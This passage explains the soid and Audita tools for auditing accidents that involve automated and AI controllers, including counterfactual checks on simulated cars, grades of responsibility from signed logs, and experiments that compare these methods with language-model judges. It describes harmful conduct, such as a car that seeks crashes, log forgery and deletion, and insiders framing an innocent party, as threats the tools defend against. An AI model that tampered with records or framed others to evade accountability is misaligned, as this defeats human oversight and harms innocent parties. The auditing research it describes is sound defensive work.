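In the example, a blue car enters a junction without the right of way. A red car has signalled a right turn but goes straight on, and they collide. In *soid*, a later paper on the tool, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues tested three versions of the blue car that all cause this crash. The "standard" car drives normally, the "impatient" one puts its own speed first, and the "pathological" one looks for chances to crash, as an insurance fraudster might.

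| Question about the blue car | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it decide to move? | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 4 seconds |
| Would it have moved whatever the red car signalled? | No | Yes | Yes | About 8 seconds |
| Would it have moved for any signal and any nearby position of the red car? | No | Yes | No | 166 to 220 seconds |

The two "would" questions distinguish three cars whose crash logs could look alike. The investigator decides when to stop asking questions and what the answers mean for liability.

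soid analyses the whole program, not just the learned model inside it. In another test, a correct decision tree misjudged a patient's diabetes risk because the surrounding code received pounds and inches and treated them as kilograms and metres. soid confirmed in about four seconds that a different weight would have changed the result. The same approach could help at the water plant. The small model used earlier, *dose = max(0, 3.10 − 1.25 × chlorine)*, can't command more than 3.10 mg/L at any reading of zero or above. If a plant running it logged 6.10, the fault would have to be in the code around the model, or a different model was running.

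The crashes were simulated, and Judson and colleagues leave support for deep neural networks to future work. They also assume that some other mechanism guarantees an authentic log. An edit to the log shows up in soid's results only if it changes what the program would have done. If someone changed the red car's logged signal from "right" to "none", soid would still confirm the impatient car's decision, because that car would have moved either way, and the case would no longer include the red driver's misleading signal.

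### Audita: grading several parties

soid examines one program, but several controllers, companies and people may have contributed to an accident. Du and Chen designed Audita to work out which of them did and to what degree. Every command carries its author, its content, the effect it should have, the hashes of the messages it responds to, and a signature over all of these. Citing a message amounts to an admission that the author acted because of it. The recorder seals batches of commands under published Merkle tree heads.

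Audita then sorts the evidence into certified, suspect and missing records. A record is certified if its signature, citations, delivery receipts and inclusion proof are all valid. It is suspect if it is present but fails any of these tests. It is missing if a certified message, a receipt or a sealed batch refers to it but nobody can produce it. Only certified records can support a finding against anyone.

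The causal test starts from the harm and follows the citations backwards. It discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, such as an order to a pump that someone had locked. It then looks for a minimal set of commands *X* whose removal would have prevented the harm, while a set of other events *W* stays as it actually was. Every party with a command in *X* receives the grade

*ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)*

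where |*X*| and |*W*| are the numbers of items in the sets. If a party appears in several such sets, its highest grade counts. Audita reruns the incident without *X* to confirm each result before reporting it.

Suppose the AI controller and a maintenance program both order 6.10 mg/L in the same second, nothing blocks either command, and either alone would cause an overdose. The overdose still happens if only one command is removed, so a test that removes them one at a time identifies neither as a cause. Removing both prevents it, so *X* contains both commands, *W* is empty, and each party's grade is 1/(2 + 0) = ½.

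The grades are not shares of the blame. If the overdose had required both commands, removing either would have prevented it, and each party would have a grade of 1. *W* is empty in all of Du and Chen's scenarios, so their experiments hardly test that part of the formula.

Audita calls a party culpable only if it contributed to the harm and broke a duty registered in advance, so a high grade alone isn't enough. Failing to act can count, for example when a supervisor never sends a required halt.

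### Three assumptions and five theorems

Audita's guarantees assume that investigators can rerun every component exactly, that the parties influence one another only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. Each assumption could fail at a water plant. A model hosted by another company may not give the same answer twice, so rerunning it would provide only statistical evidence. A technician can shout an instruction across the room without it being recorded, and an intruder may already have stolen a signing key.

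Du and Chen prove five theorems, which in plain words are:

1. A party whose own certified conduct kept to its duties is never found culpable, whatever others sign or delete.
2. If insiders depart from their declared normal behaviour and so make an innocent party look more involved, a replay can identify which departures did it.
3. Deleting evidence can't silently clear a guilty party. The gap shows up with its author's name, and the top of that party's range doesn't fall below its original grade.
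4. Where honest mistakes are possible, no auditor relying on the record alone can both clear everyone who followed the rules and convict everyone whose wrong answer caused harm.
5. Nobody can misuse the identification in the second theorem to convict a party whose departure broke no duty.

As Du and Chen acknowledge, the first theorem follows largely from the definition of culpability, which requires a breach. The protection is therefore only as good as the list of duties. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of culpability reversed in 69.8 per cent of cases.

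### What the experiments found

In one set of experiments, several language models worked together on school mathematics problems. Du and Chen measured the total difference between the reported grades and the correct ones. The error was 0.159 for the version of Audita that doesn't need the right answers, 0.223 for the best alternative (a method from game theory), and 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. In 95 to 98 per cent of the failures, more than one party was responsible, so a judge that names a single culprit would leave out the others.

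A second set used simulated accidents in a factory with several robots. Audita recovered the correct grades exactly in every accident structure. In 300 accidents that had no culprit, it assigned no blame, while the language-model judges always named a culprit, even though the instructions allowed them to answer "none".

Audita's perfect score shows that the program implements its definition of responsibility, not that a court would accept that definition. The correct answers came from separately written code that used the same definition. The judging methods ran on Qwen2.5-72B, a much weaker model than the best of 2026. On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, a cut-down version of Audita named the right agent 40.8 per cent of the time. Two of the three judging methods did slightly better, at 41.3 and 41.8 per cent, and the third reached 51.1 per cent.

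The method also slows down quickly as incidents become more complicated. It took 0.92 seconds to analyse an incident with 8 interacting commands and 62 seconds to analyse one with 14. When the researchers moved 31 per cent of the coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita failed to assign some of the responsibility but didn't assign too much to anyone. None of the tests involved a physical robot.

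### Deleted evidence and innocent parties

Forged records made no difference to Audita's verdicts, because they never became certified. The same forgeries in an unsigned log framed an innocent party in all 450 trials. Deletion is harder to handle. In the overdose example, suppose that someone deletes the maintenance program's command after the recorder has sealed the batch. The seal shows that a record existed, so Audita calculates the grades with and without the missing command:

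| Party | Grade if the command counts | Grade if it doesn't | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI controller | ½ | 1 | ½ to 1 |
| Maintenance program | ½ | 0 | 0 to ½ |

The reported range of grades widens because the remaining evidence no longer rules out that the AI controller acted alone. In 450 deletion tests, the range always included the correct grade. This protection covers only sealed batches, so a command deleted before its batch is sealed may leave no detectable gap.

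An insider with a valid key can also make an innocent party part of the cause of an accident. Suppose a technician sends a routine message that the probe is clean, and a malicious program orders an overdose only if it receives that message, which it then cites. A replay would correctly show that the overdose would not have happened without the technician's message.

A subtler attack makes a harm depend on the victim. For example, two robots may have routes that would each cause a collision in the same corridor. The attacker was due to send one of them but holds it back, so the collision now depends entirely on the victim's robot following its ordinary route. The attacker's command did not cause the collision, but it left the victim as the only party who could have prevented it.

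Du and Chen ran both kinds of attack in 600 simulated incidents. The victim's grade rose to 1 every time, but Audita never found the victim culpable and always identified the attacker. A newspaper or a hurried insurer might still mistake the grade, which indicates involvement, for a finding of guilt.

### Whether missing records should count against their keeper

If a court acts only on the lower end of the range in the table above, the maintenance program's owner can cut its responsibility from ½ to 0 by destroying one record. Under such a rule, an operator who deletes a record it knows is damaging risks only a penalty for the deletion. Counting missing records against whoever kept them removes this incentive to delete. It also gives honest operators a reason to pay for backups, which they can arrange far more easily than an injured customer can.

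Records can disappear by accident as well as by deletion. Memory cards fail, power cuts destroy the last few entries, and a crash can smash the recorder. The more often this happens, the weaker a missing record is as evidence of fault. Suppose that one operator in five is at fault, and that half of those delete the damaging record. If accidents destroy 1 per cent of records, about 93 per cent of operators with a missing record are at fault. If accidents destroy 20 per cent, the figure is only 43 per cent, so most operators with a missing record did nothing wrong.

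A competitor or a dismissed employee could also exploit a strict rule by deleting an operator's records to make the operator look guilty, much as an attacker can trigger an alarm to stop a plant. Audita reports the author of each missing message, but the author may not be the party that stored it. If a factory loses a robot maker's commands, the gap shouldn't count against the robot maker.

A missing record should count against its keeper when independent evidence shows that it existed, the keeper had a duty to preserve it, and the keeper can't give a credible innocent explanation. The inference should cover only what the record would have shown. A missing dose record might justify assuming that the dose was too high, but not that the overdose made a particular person ill. US federal courts are more cautious. Under Rule 37(e), a judge may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic data was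 unfavourable to the party that lost it only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of it. Intent is hard to prove, as the plaintiffs found in the Tesla case.

Keeping a second copy of the records outside the operator's control makes disputes over missing records less likely. If accidents destroy 1 per cent of records at each of two independent sites, they destroy both copies of only one record in 10,000. An operator who refused an inexpensive second copy has a much weaker claim that missing records were lost by accident.
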